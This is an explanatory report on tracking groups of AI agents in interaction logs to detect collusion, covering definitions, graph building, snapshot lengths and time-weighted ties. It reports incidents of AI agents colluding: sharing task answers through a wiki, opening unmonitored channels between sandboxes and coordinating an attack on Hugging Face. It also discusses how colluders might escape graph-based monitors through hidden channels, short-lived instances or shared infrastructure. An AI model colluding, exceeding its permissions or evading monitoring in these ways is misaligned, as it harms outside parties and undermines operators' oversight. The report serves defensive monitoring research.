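# Tracking groups of AI agents over time to detect collusion

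## What is being tracked, and what counts as collusion

Dynamic community detection methods find groups in a changing network and follow each group through time. Researchers have used them on records of phone calls, emails and face-to-face contact. An operator of AI agents could use them on the agents' logs. In this report, an agent is one running instance of an AI system that acts over many steps with tools, unless described as an account or model.

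The operator's main difficulty is scale. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes deployments in which thousands of agents have millions of interactions a day, more than human overseers can follow. Nearly all of this traffic may be work the operator asked for, but some may be the start of unauthorized cooperation. In 2026, for example, thousands of agents turned a small German wiki into a message board and passed each other the answers to their tasks. Each message in such an exchange can look harmless by itself. Examining who contacts whom, how often and for how long takes less work than reading the text, and it might show which groups' messages should be read more closely.

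### Graphs, snapshots and communities

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. In an interaction graph, the nodes are agents, and the edges record messages, shared work or similar actions. An edge can have a weight, a number that represents how strong the tie is, such as how many messages the two agents exchanged.

A message lasts only an instant, so a graph of the contacts at one exact moment would be almost empty. Analysts therefore usually combine the events of a time window, such as an hour or a day, into one graph called a snapshot. The survey *Community Discovery in Dynamic Networks* (Rossetti and Cazabet, 2017) represents the history of a network as an ordered list of snapshots, $G_1, G_2, \dots, G_t$. Each snapshot has its own nodes and edges, so agents can appear or drop out between snapshots.

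A community is a set of nodes that an algorithm groups together because they have closer ties to each other than to the rest of the graph. A dynamic community is a chain of communities in successive snapshots that the analyst treats as one group. Rossetti and Cazabet formally define it as a set of pairs, each consisting of a node and the periods when it is a member, so one agent may belong from Monday to Friday and another on Monday and again on Thursday. A coalition is a set of agents that actually act together, whether or not an algorithm finds them.

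Algorithms need a way to score one division of a graph against another. A common score is modularity, which the physicists Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004. It takes the share of edges that fall inside groups and subtracts the share expected by chance:

$$Q = \sum_c \left[ \frac{L_c}{m} - \left( \frac{d_c}{2m} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of edges in the graph and $L_c$ is the number inside group $c$. The degree of a node is the number of edges that end at it, and $d_c$ is the sum of the degrees in the group. The squared term, $(d_c/2m)^2$, is roughly the chance that both ends of an edge would lie in group $c$ if we cut every edge in half and rejoined the $2m$ loose ends at random.

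Suppose agents A, B and C all exchange messages with each other, D, E and F do the same, and C and D are also in contact. The graph is two triangles joined by one edge, with seven edges in all. Each triangle contains three edges, and its agents' degrees add up to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, out of 14 for the whole graph. Each triangle therefore contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 5/28 to the modularity score, and the two together score 5/14, or about 0.357. Moving C into the group with D, E and F lowers the score to about 0.122, and putting all six agents in one group gives zero.

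Weighting the edges can change which division scores highest, because the formula then uses sums of weights instead of counts of edges. If C and D exchange ten messages while every other pair in contact exchanges one, the score for the division into triangles falls to −0.125. A division into the pairs AB, CD and EF now scores higher, at about 0.156.

Rossetti and Cazabet call the problem of dividing a network into groups ill-posed, because the same network can have several divisions that each capture something valid about it. A high score therefore does not show that a division is the true one.

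### Definitions of collusion

Collusion has no agreed definition either, and the definition chosen determines which groups a monitor should flag. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines it very broadly, as "unwanted cooperation" between AI systems. The standard example is cooperation between sellers in a market, since buyers depend on them competing. Hammond and colleagues note that the word usually implies secrecy, and often a broken law or rule, but their definition requires neither. Their taxonomy lists collusion as one of three ways groups of AI systems can fail. The other two are miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate.

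Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) wanted a definition of collusion that a statistical test could use. Their paper, *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, is mainly about detecting collusion from models' internal activations. They start from the definition in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott et al., 2023), under which agents collude against victims if every colluder has higher utility, and every victim lower utility, than under some other joint behaviour. An agent's utility is a number for how well an outcome serves it. Rose and colleagues object that language-model agents may have no coherent utilities, that agents can change roles during a run, and that the definition leaves out communication. In their view, agents that don't communicate are only coordinating.

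Under Rose and colleagues' replacement definition, a group of two or more agents colludes at a given time if its members have communicated by then and every member takes an action that harms someone outside the group. Communication can be direct, through intermediaries or by observing each other's past actions. The platform's operator decides what counts as harm. A stricter version also requires that the agents would not have taken the harmful action without the communication. Rose and colleagues set that version aside because checking it requires rerunning events with messages removed, which a monitor often cannot do.

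The Nightingale Collective, the group that investigated the wiki incident, defines collusion differently. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, quotes the group's definition that agents collude when they work together to do better at a task "in a way their developers did not intend". This definition doesn't require anyone to lose anything, so two agents that swap answers during a test are colluding even if the only harm is to the test itself.

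The definitions give different answers about whether the Hugging Face incident of 2026 was collusion. In that incident, OpenAI's agents opened unmonitored channels between their sandboxes and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. In the comments on *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader says collusion simply means a secret agreement. A reply cites the outside investigators' finding that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to evade detection by humans. By the reader's definition, then, the agents did not collude, although people routinely say they did. The table adds a second case, pricing programs that learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages.

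| Definition | Hugging Face agents | Pricing programs that never exchange messages |
|---|---|---|
| Secret agreement | No, or only doubtfully | No |
| Foxabbott et al.: colluders gain, victims lose | Only if the company counts as a player | Only if the buyers count as players |
| Hammond and colleagues: unwanted cooperation | Yes | Yes |
| Rose and colleagues: communication and harm to outsiders | Yes | Arguable |
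| Nightingale Collective: advantage that developers did not intend | Yes | Yes, if the developers did not intend it |

The entry is "arguable" because of the clause about past actions. Two programs that read each other's posted prices are observing each other's past actions, so they seem to meet the condition on communication. However, most economists would call their behaviour tacit collusion, which needs no communication.

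Another question is whether a failed attempt counts as collusion. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), a study of monitors for groups of agents that vote on a decision, leaves the evaluator to choose between counting only the runs in which every colluder voted for the target and counting every attempt. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion, separates the behaviour specified in the agents' prompts from the behaviour they show. Agents whose prompts call for collusion may show almost none, which *Colosseum* classes as attempted collusion. Agents may also collude when no prompt called for it. An operator who wants an early warning has good reason to count attempts, but Rose and colleagues' definition would exclude them until the harmful action occurs.

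A broad definition of collusion is safer for monitoring, so the term here means joint action by a coalition that its developers or operators did not intend or that harms those outside it. The drawback is that the operator must be able to say which cooperation it intended.

### Four assumptions behind the method

An interaction graph doesn't record intentions or harm, and none of the definitions of collusion mentions density or duration. A monitor that tracks communities can therefore find collusion only if four further assumptions hold, at least roughly. These are tested in the following sections.

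A graph of interactions can reveal colluders only if the logs record how they interact. In the experiments of *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, two or more colluders share a private channel that neither the monitor nor the other agents can see, so a graph of the public messages would contain no trace of it. Collusion between pricing programs is even harder to detect because there is no hidden message to recover. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations in which such programs learned to charge more than competitive prices without any explicit communication. An operator could still draw edges between agents that act alike. This fits Rossetti and Cazabet's survey, which defines a community by closely correlated actions and treats a direct connection as only one kind. But Idowu and colleagues warn that shared training data or similar architectures can produce false signs of coordination. Many deployed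 agents are copies of one model, so they may act alike without colluding.

The ties among colluders also have to be denser than those among other agents. Economic research gives this some support, since collusion is easier for a small set of actors who deal with each other repeatedly and can watch what the others do. But Rose and colleagues' condition on communication is much weaker, because a chain of intermediaries is enough to meet it. Ten agents who pass instructions down a line need only nine of the 45 possible ties, while an ordinary team of ten in which everyone talks to everyone has all 45, so the honest team stands out more on the graph.

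The ties have to last over several snapshots, with enough of the same members for the analyst to recognise the group. Cartel theory also suggests that ties must last, because a stable cartel has to detect and punish members who cheat, which takes repeated contact. AI agents are less stable than firms. As Idowu and colleagues note, a developer can copy, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost, and a group whose members last ten minutes is hard to follow from one day to the next. One countermeasure they discuss, repeatedly changing the agents' pseudonyms, makes stable partnerships harder to form but also prevents the monitor from following the agents, unless the operator keeps a private list of which pseudonym belongs to which agent.

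Finally, lasting density has to distinguish colluders from honest teams. This is probably the weakest of the four. Coding agents that share a project for a week will be in constant contact because their work requires it. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* points out that developers train agents to coordinate on large coding tasks, and that situations where people want coordination closely resemble those where they don't. The honest groups in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* include agents that coordinate in a private channel for legitimate reasons and agents that refuse instructions to collude. A graph of contacts might show either group as a tight cluster. Even if density cannot separate honest groups from dishonest ones, a tracker would still give the operator a list of lasting groups to compare with the assigned teams. A group that matches no assigned team would be a reasonable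 place to start reading messages.

### Existing work on AI agents

A limited search in December 2026 found no published study that carries out the whole procedure on deployed AI agents, from logs to snapshots to tracked groups to a judgement about collusion. Murtuza's analysis of the wiki logs is the closest on real data. It sorts edits of the same page into time windows, builds a network of coordination and compares the result with randomized data. Its main test uses pairs of edits to check whether different agents tend to edit close together in time. This test covers the whole population of agents and does not identify a lasting group within it.

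*TerraLingua* (2026) comes closer in finding communities, though it studies agents in a simulation. Its graph combines several kinds of tie, including messages, presence in the same place and exchanges of energy or artifacts. An algorithm then finds overlapping communities, and a language model helps analyse the logs of each. The edge weights are totals over the entire simulation, so a community can include agents that never existed at the same time. The totals also don't show when a group formed, which an operator who wants early warning would most want to know.

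## Turning agent logs into a network

An agent log lists events such as sending a message, opening a file or handing over a subtask. To turn the log into an interaction graph, an analyst has to decide what the nodes are, what the edges are, and what to do about objects that nearly every agent uses. The analyst makes these choices before searching for groups, and a poor choice can hide a coalition or make one appear where none exists.

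### Choosing the nodes

Methods for tracking groups take the nodes as given. For example, *Challenges in Community Discovery on Temporal Networks* (Cazabet and Rossetti, 2019) includes a ready-made set of nodes in its definition of a temporal network. But a record of who belonged to a group means little unless node A on Tuesday is the same thing as node A on Monday. In phone records, the phone number is usually enough to establish this, but AI agents have no identifier as dependable.

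The coarsest choice of node is the underlying model. It is stable, since a model's identity lasts until someone retrains it, as Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity*. But one configuration of one model can run as thousands of instances at once. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who examined the records at OpenAI's offices, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of them were instances of a single research model and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, so a graph of models would have shown only two nodes.

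Credentials, such as the API keys that identify a program to an online service, have a similar problem. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 45.6% of organizations run their agents on shared API keys, while only 21.9% treat each agent as a separate identity. If fifty agents share one key, the graph shows them as a single very busy node and hides the contacts among them.

Accounts are more fine-grained, but their owners can discard or rename them. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 125 papers on social media, describes some campaigns that create accounts for a single task and then abandon them, and others in which several accounts use the same username at different times. Researchers treat this name swapping as a sign of coordination, but they can see it only if the platform also gives each account a permanent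 number.

Names that agents choose for themselves are even weaker identifiers. The Hugging Face agents met on an unsanctioned message board where any agent could post under any name. On July 13, one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action nobody wanted. At least 19 agents then published cryptographic keys so others could check who had written what. By the end of that day they had sent 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the messages on the board. An agent's name can also change. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* is about Paul, an agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5.

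In that 2026 paper, Paul could start answering questions about its identity with "I'm Claude", even though it still remembered having been Paul. A monitor that identified agents by names in the text would have recorded one agent leaving and another arriving.

Using each running instance as a node is the most exact choice, but an instance may not last. An agent that restarts every ten minutes produces 144 nodes a day, each with only a few edges. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) proposes identifying an agent by its stored identity, memory and code, which can survive a change of model, process or server. That would combine the 144 nodes into one, but the monitor would then need a rule for cases where someone copies the same memory into two processes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which deals with legal liability, considers counting by model, by instance or by shared goals. Counting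 by goals would not work here, because a coalition with one goal would become a single node and the monitor could not detect it as a group.

It is probably safest to make each running instance a node, with its name, account, credential and model stored as attributes, because an analyst can merge instances later but cannot split a node if the log never separated its events. The log should also record which earlier instance's memory or task each instance took over. Merging can lose information, however. On the Hugging Face board, the founding agent passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which went on to direct work by hundreds of others. An analyst who merged the two because they had the same task would miss the handover.

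An operator can match names to instances afterwards if it has kept full transcripts. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI system search about 1,300 transcripts for their origin. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely agent behind another six. The platform would need less work to stamp every event with an instance number when it happens.

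### Choosing the edges

A direct message gives the simplest edge, with a sender, a recipient and a time. But a graph built only from direct messages can miss most of the contact between agents. Wijk and colleagues classified 24,778 of the roughly 63,000 messages on the Hugging Face board, or about 39%, as aimed at particular agents. The others were mainly for anyone who read them.

Delegation, in which one agent gives another a task, is rarer and is better evidence of who is in charge. The newer agent mentioned above sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. Some of the nine had no direct contact with it, so only a path of delegation edges connects them to their coordinator. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying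 such chains over several steps, so an operator may have to reconstruct them from the message text.

An edge can also connect two agents that did the same thing to the same object. In their survey, Mannocci and colleagues call this a co-action. On social media, the usual co-actions are sharing the same post, linking to the same site or using the same hashtag. For AI agents, co-actions might be editing the same page, fetching the same obscure file or calling the same tool with the same unusual input.

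Edges of this last kind form a coordination network, in which an edge means that two agents acted alike, usually at about the same time, even if they were never in contact. In an interaction network, an edge means that one agent contacted another. If A sends B a message, the interaction network joins them. If C and D download the same rare file within a minute of each other, the coordination network joins them. If C and D have a hidden channel, this link may expose them when the interaction network cannot. But they may also have downloaded the file because they had the same assignment.

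Research on coordination networks has settled on four steps, which the survey sets out:

1. Select the users to study, often the most active ones.
2. Join users who performed the same co-actions, with a weight for how similar their behaviour was.
3. Remove weak or insignificant edges.
4. Run a community detection algorithm on what is left.

The first and third steps can discard the colluders. Choosing the most active accounts, which suits propaganda because it needs volume, may miss an agent that acts only once to leak a password. The third step removes weak edges, and Mannocci and colleagues write that researchers typically choose the cut-off arbitrarily and that a value that suits one dataset is unsuitable for another. Some studies instead keep only the edges that pass a statistical test, whatever their weight. Another option is to count only compound actions, such as using the same hashtag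 and mentioning the same user in one post. Two accounts are less likely to match on these by chance, but this rule misses looser coordination.

### When many agents use one object

Suppose that 300 agents write to one message board. The log contains agents and objects, and the analyst wants a graph of agents alone, so the obvious rule is to join every pair of agents that used the same object. Network scientists call this a projection. It gives

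$$\frac{300 \times 299}{2} = 44{,}850$$

edges from a single board, and the 300 agents become one solid cluster. If five of them also share a private file, the file adds no new edges. It only raises the weight of ten existing ones from 1 to 2. Doubling the number of agents to 600 roughly quadruples the number of edges, to 179,700. A wiki's front page has the same effect.

Real data can come close to this extreme. In *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior*, Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues (2025) linked Twitter users who had mentioned the same accounts during the 2019 British election campaign. The resulting network had 61,177 users and 1.147 billion edges, about 61% of all possible pairs. A threshold of 48 shared actions cut it to 19,929 users and 6.1 million edges.

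One remedy is to give popular objects less weight. The usual formula, TF-IDF, comes from text search, where it keeps common words from dominating. If agent $a$ used object $o$ a total of $f_{a,o}$ times, and $n_o$ of the $N$ agents used it at all, the weight is

$$w_{a,o} = f_{a,o} \ln\frac{N}{n_o}$$

All 300 agents used the board, so its weight is ln(300/300) = 0. Five agents used the private file, so each use has a weight of ln(300/5) ≈ 4.09. This weighting reduces the network from 44,850 edges to the ten that join those five agents.

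One extra agent can undo this result. Analysts usually compare two agents by the cosine similarity of their lists of weights, which depends on the weights' proportions, not their size. If the data includes one more agent that never used the board, the board's weight rises from zero to ln(301/300), or about 0.003. The 295 agents that used only the board then have identical proportions, so each pair has the maximum similarity of 1, and 43,365 edges return. Short-lived agents are especially prone to this because they touch few objects. Requiring a minimum number of shared actions helps, and Mannocci and colleagues do this before they look at similarity.

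Another remedy is to skip the projection and keep both agents and objects as nodes. The board then needs only 300 edges, one per agent, and the graph still shows who used what. The modularity formula must change, because no edge can join two agents. The share of edges expected by chance in group $c$ becomes $a_c b_c / m^2$, where $a_c$ is the sum of the agents' degrees in the group and $b_c$ is the sum of the objects' degrees. An analyst can also project onto the objects instead of the agents, which the survey treats as another view of the same actions. This has some appeal when the agents are short-lived, since a file or page may outlast all its users.

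The third remedy is to leave the hubs out. For the British election data, Mannocci and colleagues removed the hashtags used to collect the tweets, mentions of the two main parties and their leaders, and links to sites such as YouTube and Google. Two people both linking to YouTube is no reason to suspect them of conspiring. With AI agents, it is harder to know which hubs are safe to remove. The Hugging Face agents built their board inside a package repository, a store of software that OpenAI provided for its agents, so an analyst who removed the repository as ordinary infrastructure would also have removed the channel the agents were using.

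For this reason, a monitor should keep the graph of agents and objects as its permanent record, and down-weight or remove hubs only for particular analyses. Dividing a large object into smaller ones also helps. For example, the Hugging Face board had mailboxes for individual agents, one of which collected 124 entries. Two agents that wrote to the same mailbox have more in common than two that only wrote on the same board, which had 1,200 users.

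### Merging kinds of tie or keeping them apart

Logs usually record several kinds of tie between agents. The analyst can combine them into one graph, as *TerraLingua* did, or build a multiplex network, which keeps each kind as a separate layer over the same agents. Mannocci and colleagues compared these approaches on two Twitter datasets. One contained 11.3 million tweets from the month before the British election. The other covered 2009 to 2018 and contained 3,293 accounts from a Russian information operation and 31,303 control accounts that had used the same hashtags on the same dates.

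For each dataset they built five layers, one for each way of connecting two users: retweeting the same post, replying to the same post, mentioning the same account, using the same hashtag or linking to the same address. They then looked for groups in single layers, in the union of the layers (which keeps an edge if any layer has it), in their intersection (which keeps an edge only if all five have it) and in the multiplex network itself. The table gives the results for Louvain, a widely used algorithm that searches for divisions with high modularity, and for its multiplex version.

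| Network | British data: users | British data: groups | Russian data: users | Russian data: groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retweets only | 17,891 | 100 | 3,397 | 453 |
| Union of the layers | 39,646 | 169 | 6,921 | 790 |
| Intersection of the layers | 257 | 27 | 6 | 3 |
| Layers kept separate | 39,646 | 180 | 6,921 | 798 |

The intersection is too strict, because few users coordinate in all five ways, and few AI agents would exchange messages, share files and also call the same tools. Relying on a single layer is also risky. In the British data, the retweet and mention layers gave the same large groups, but the retweet and reply layers had none in common, and it was hard to tell beforehand which layer would matter.

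The comparison between the union and the separate layers is closer. With Louvain, the multiplex method lost only two of the large single-layer groups in the British data and one in the Russian data, while the union lost more. However, the two British groups that the multiplex method lost were highly coordinated. Keeping the single-layer groups is also a weak test, because nobody knows which of the British groups were real.

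The Russian data is a better test because it has labels. The multiplex method found 40 groups of campaign accounts, substantially more than the union. It found only slightly more of the groups that the single layers had also found, 15 compared with the union's 12. Nearly all the large groups consisted almost entirely of campaign accounts or almost entirely of controls. This is a good separation, but ordinary users also formed tight groups, and only the labels showed which groups belonged to the campaign. Removing weak edges eliminated 79% of the controls from the mention layer, but also 35% of the campaign accounts.

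The advantage depended on the algorithm. With Infomap, which looks for areas where a random walker on the network would linger, the multiplex version put nearly all the British users into a few huge groups, and the union did better. In the Russian data, its largest group was 81% campaign accounts and 19% controls. Mannocci and colleagues also tested only one strength for the links between layers with each algorithm. Their results come from Twitter accounts and may not carry over to AI agents. Still, an operator loses little by storing the layers separately, since they are easy to merge later and can't be recovered from the totals alone.

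### Coordination that leaves no edge

Some contact between agents never enters the log. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the package repository. Wijk and colleagues also found agents passing files to each other through outside services and Hugging Face datasets. With more complete logs, the graph would include these contacts as edges.

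Better logging does not help when agents align without contact. For example, one agent created a mailbox on the board on the evening of July 9, and nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent found the board's main list overcrowded and set up its own inbox. Wijk and colleagues believe that it had the idea independently. A third agent later looked at an existing inbox and deliberately copied the convention. A coordination network that joined all agents with mailboxes would have the same edge for the independent invention as for the copy. The investigators could tell the two apart only by reading the agents' reasoning.

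The same ambiguity arises with copies of one model, which share their training, and with pricing programs that respond the same way to a public signal. The analyst could add the signal to the graph as an object, but this creates the same problem as the message board. If 300 pricing agents read one public price list, projecting the list joins all 44,850 pairs and leaving it out joins none, so neither graph shows which agents are working together to keep prices high.

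## Choosing the length of a snapshot

The length of the time window affects which agents a snapshot links. If the window is very short, most snapshots are nearly empty. If it is very long, a snapshot links agents that used the same page hours apart for unrelated reasons.

Suppose five agents edit one wiki page on the same morning: A at 9:02, B at 9:04, C at 9:06, D at 9:31 and E at 9:48. A, B and C are working together, while D and E have unrelated tasks. The analyst links two agents if they edited the page in the same window. The first window starts at 9:00.

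| Window length | Edges | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | A–B | C is missing |
| 1 hour | All ten pairs | D and E look like members |

The five-minute windows miss C because a boundary falls at 9:05, between B's edit and C's. A ten-minute window would have joined exactly the right three agents, but the analyst can't know that beforehand.

Boundaries between windows can remove many ties. If two actions are $g$ minutes apart and the windows are $L$ minutes long, a boundary separates them with probability $g/L$, which averages one half over all gaps from zero to $L$. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) warns that fixed windows can lose up to 50% of potential connections unless the window slides continuously. Many analysts therefore use overlapping windows, each starting before the last one ends. Another option in the survey by Mannocci and colleagues is to start a window at each action. A five-minute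 window that started with A's edit at 9:02 would include B and C. Direct messages don't lose ties this way, because a single message creates an edge in whichever window it falls.

### Looking for a natural time scale

One way to choose a length is to look at how often pairs of agents are in contact. *Universal time scales linking structure and dynamics in temporal networks* (de Meijere, Karsai and Iñiguez, 2026) used 39 datasets, including emails, Wikipedia edits and face-to-face meetings, to measure how often a tie that was absent in one snapshot appeared in the next. A given tie is almost always absent in very short snapshots and almost always present in very long ones, so ties change most often at some length in between, as they did in every dataset.

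The position of the peak is easy to calculate if contacts between two agents come at random, with an average gap of $\tau$. A window of length $\eta$ then contains no contact with probability $e^{-\eta/\tau}$. The probability that one window has no contact and the next has at least one is

$$P^+ = e^{-\eta/\tau}\left(1 - e^{-\eta/\tau}\right)$$

This is largest when $e^{-\eta/\tau} = 1/2$, which gives $\eta = \tau \ln 2$, or about $0.69\tau$. For two agents that exchange a message every 20 minutes on average, the peak is at about 14 minutes. When contacts come in bursts separated by long silences, the peak moves to longer windows, and in some data it may fall after the end of the record. Overlap between the windows did not move the peak in the datasets.

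The peak gives an analyst a rough starting scale, but it may not be the best window. Ties change most at the peak, which makes groups harder to follow, so a somewhat longer window may work better. De Meijere and colleagues also left out pairs with fewer than ten contacts, which would exclude two agents that pass a password once.

AI agents complicate the choice because many run on a schedule. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a scheduler called the heartbeat wakes each agent to check the site. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) gives the default interval as 30 minutes, while *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes it as four hours or more. The platform changed its instructions several times, which may explain the difference. A snapshot longer than this interval includes a visit from nearly every active agent, so it can link agents that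 share only a schedule and a popular post.

Once awake, the agents act much faster than this. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the median time to a post's first comment was 55 seconds, and that 26.1% of the gaps between actions by the 100 most active agents were shorter than a second. Li found four accounts that coordinated to within a second and produced 32% of all comments in the data. A one-minute snapshot could not show how closely those accounts were synchronized.

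Ordinary teams can also act on a regular schedule. The coding system in *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) collects progress reports from its agents and sends them all a combined update about every four minutes. If the log includes these reports, a five-minute window will repeatedly show the whole team acting together. An operator who knows the schedule can remove these events before building the graph, but has to keep up with changes to the schedule. When Moltbook redesigned its heartbeat in March 2026, the number of posts per day halved.

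### What happened with influence campaigns

The most direct test of window length comes from social media. Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, used data on 14 influence campaigns whose participating accounts are known. They linked two accounts with an edge if both had reposted the same post within a window, and weighted the edge by the number of such posts. They tried windows of 10 seconds, 1 minute, 15 minutes, 1 hour, 6 hours, 12 hours and 1 day. For each length, they merged every two consecutive windows into one graph by adding the edge weights, and searched that graph for groups with the Louvain algorithm.

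Longer windows produced more groups in almost every campaign. In one Chinese campaign, the average number of groups per graph rose from 2.9 with ten-second windows to 576 with one-day windows. Average group size changed much less, so the longer windows mostly revealed additional groups rather than merging everyone into a few large ones.

Panayiotou and colleagues measured a group's precision as the share of its members that belonged to the campaign. They looked at windows in which campaign accounts made up the majority of at least one group. Precision was often very high with the shortest windows. It generally fell as the windows grew, because the campaign's groups then included ordinary users who had reposted the same material hours later.

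However, short windows did not work for every campaign. In the datasets labelled Egypt and UAE, and Ghana and Nigeria, a group with a campaign majority appeared in more than 80% of windows even when the windows were short. In the Armenian campaign and one of the two Venezuelan ones, the share was close to zero for short windows. Accounts in these two campaigns acted more slowly or had long inactive periods. Most of the other campaigns fell between these extremes.

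A monitor might still catch the campaign even if the share is low. A day contains 8,640 ten-second windows, so a group that appeared in 1% of them would appear 86 times. But an operator would have to notice those 86 appearances among all the other groups, without the labels that the researchers had.

Panayiotou and colleagues repeated the tests with windows that overlapped by 50% and by 80%, and precision and recall hardly changed. Recall here is the share of campaign accounts that appeared in at least one group, so it does not measure whether the accounts were grouped together.

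A group can still be detected after it loses some of its connections, so the finding is compatible with the warning about losing half of them. If a boundary separates B and C, other shared reposts may still connect them. Merging consecutive windows also helps because it puts both accounts in the same graph, although it does not restore the missing edge. Panayiotou and colleagues acknowledge that merging may have hidden some of the benefit of overlapping windows. A small coalition that acts together only once has no other ties connecting its members, so an operator looking for one should probably still use overlapping windows.

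Removing weak edges, a common practice, can also discard real coordination when windows are short. With one-minute windows, the largest group in the Egypt and UAE data consisted almost entirely of campaign accounts for most of the campaign, but its members rarely had more than one repost in common within a minute. A rule that required several shared actions per window could have deleted this group.

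These results come from reposts alone, so the particular lengths may not suit AI agents. But no single length worked for all 14 campaigns, and that will probably be true for groups of AI agents too.

### Episodes that last minutes

*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) provides evidence on how long joint activity among AI agents lasts on the platform Moltbook. Its data covers 30 days from January 28, 2026, and contains 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments. The paper defines a coordination episode as at least five agents acting on the same target within ten minutes, for example by commenting on one post, and merges overlapping episodes.

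The paper reports 5,479 episodes around posts, with an average of 8.78 agents. It gives their average duration as four minutes and says 98.33% lasted less than 24 hours. The two figures cannot both be right, because if 1.67% of episodes lasted at least a day, those alone would raise the average to at least 24 minutes. Four minutes may instead be the length of a typical episode. The data also contains 13 episodes around comments, with an average of 4.15 agents, which is impossible if each episode must have at least five.

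The durations are short partly because of how an episode is defined. Five agents could carefully plan to comment on the same post on different days, and their comments would not count as an episode. A burst of comments is also weak evidence of a plan on a platform where the first comment usually arrives within a minute.

Mukherjee and colleagues do have labels for suspicious activity but describe them as weak proxies. A post counts as suspicious if Moltbook marked it as spam and it attracted a burst of activity. Nobody checked the labels by hand, and the remaining agents are not known to be innocent. Much of the activity came from accounts that Moltbook's creator used for maintenance and testing. Excluding the known accounts of this kind reduced the number of coordinated posts in the main comparison from 5,479 to 2,375.

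The number of episodes around posts also depends on the definition, and not in a regular way:

| Minimum number of agents | Within 5 minutes | Within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7,485 | 5,010 |
| 5 | 3,040 | 5,479 |
| 7 | 3,211 | 2,058 |

With ten-minute windows, the count rose when the minimum went from three agents to five, although a stricter definition might be expected to lower it. Merging could explain some of the increase, since one long episode with at least three agents may contain several separate bursts with at least five. The count is therefore a poor measure of how much coordination there was.

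Despite these problems, the data suggests that daily snapshots are too coarse for much of what agents do together. In a daily snapshot, five agents that commented on a post within four minutes have the same ties as five that commented hours apart. A rule that accepts only groups found on three successive days would also miss a coalition that forms, acts and disappears in one afternoon. Many agents don't stay active long enough to satisfy such a rule. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of Moltbook agents with at least five actions had gone quiet by the end of the 40-day record.

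Short episodes can still be part of a lasting relationship. One pair of agents in the *MoltGraph* data replied to each other 260 times, across more than 100 posts. An analyst can detect such partnerships by using a window of a few minutes to decide whether two agents acted together and a one-day snapshot to count how often they did. Mukherjee and colleagues similarly weight each edge in their graph of agents by the number of episodes the two agents shared. Panayiotou and colleagues used a single length for both purposes, so their results show that reposting the same thing on the same day is weak evidence of coordination, but they don't rule out daily snapshots built from closely timed actions.

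### Weighting ties by closeness in time

An analyst can also avoid a fixed cut-off by giving each tie a weight that fades as the gap between two actions grows. *Temporal Nuances of Coordination Network Semantics* (2021) suggested weights of this kind for ties that cross window boundaries. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, use them for every tie. For one type of action, the weight between agents $u$ and $v$ is

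$$w_{uv} = \sum_k \sum_{\Delta t} \frac{e^{-\beta \Delta t}}{n_k - 1}$$

The first sum covers every object $k$ that both agents used, such as a page or a hashtag. The second covers each time gap $\Delta t$ between one agent's action on the object and the other's next action on it. Here $n_k$ is the number of agents that used the object, so popular objects count for less. The decay rate $\beta$ sets how quickly the weight fades.

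In the wiki example, five agents edited the page, so $n_k - 1 = 4$. With a decay rate of 0.1 per minute, the weight halves about every seven minutes. A and B edited two minutes apart, so their weight is $e^{-0.2}/4 \approx 0.205$. B and C get the same weight, because no boundary separates them any more, and A and C get 0.168. D and E get 0.046, and A and E get 0.003. The three colluders now have the strongest ties to each other, although D and E still have weak ties to them.

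The analyst still has to choose $\beta$. Iannucci and colleagues try values from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.01, divide each graph into groups and keep the value that gives the highest modularity. They do this separately for each type of action, since agents may repost within seconds but reuse a hashtag over several hours. The procedure needs no labelled examples, so an operator who has never seen a case of collusion can use it. However, if agents wake in batches, the procedure may choose a $\beta$ that reflects the timing of the batches.

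They compared 20 methods on 26 labelled campaigns from the collection that Panayiotou and colleagues used. The table gives the average rank of several methods by weighted precision, where 1 would mean best on every campaign. Weighted precision is high when the campaign accounts that a method finds are in groups with few outsiders.

| Shared action | Fixed time limit | Fading weights |
|---|---|---|
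| Mentioning the same account | 3.38 | 8.00 |
| Using the same hashtag | 5.58 | 8.81 |
| Linking to the same address | 9.96 | 9.54 |
| Reposting | 11.08 | 5.85 |
| All four, as separate layers | not tested | 3.12 |

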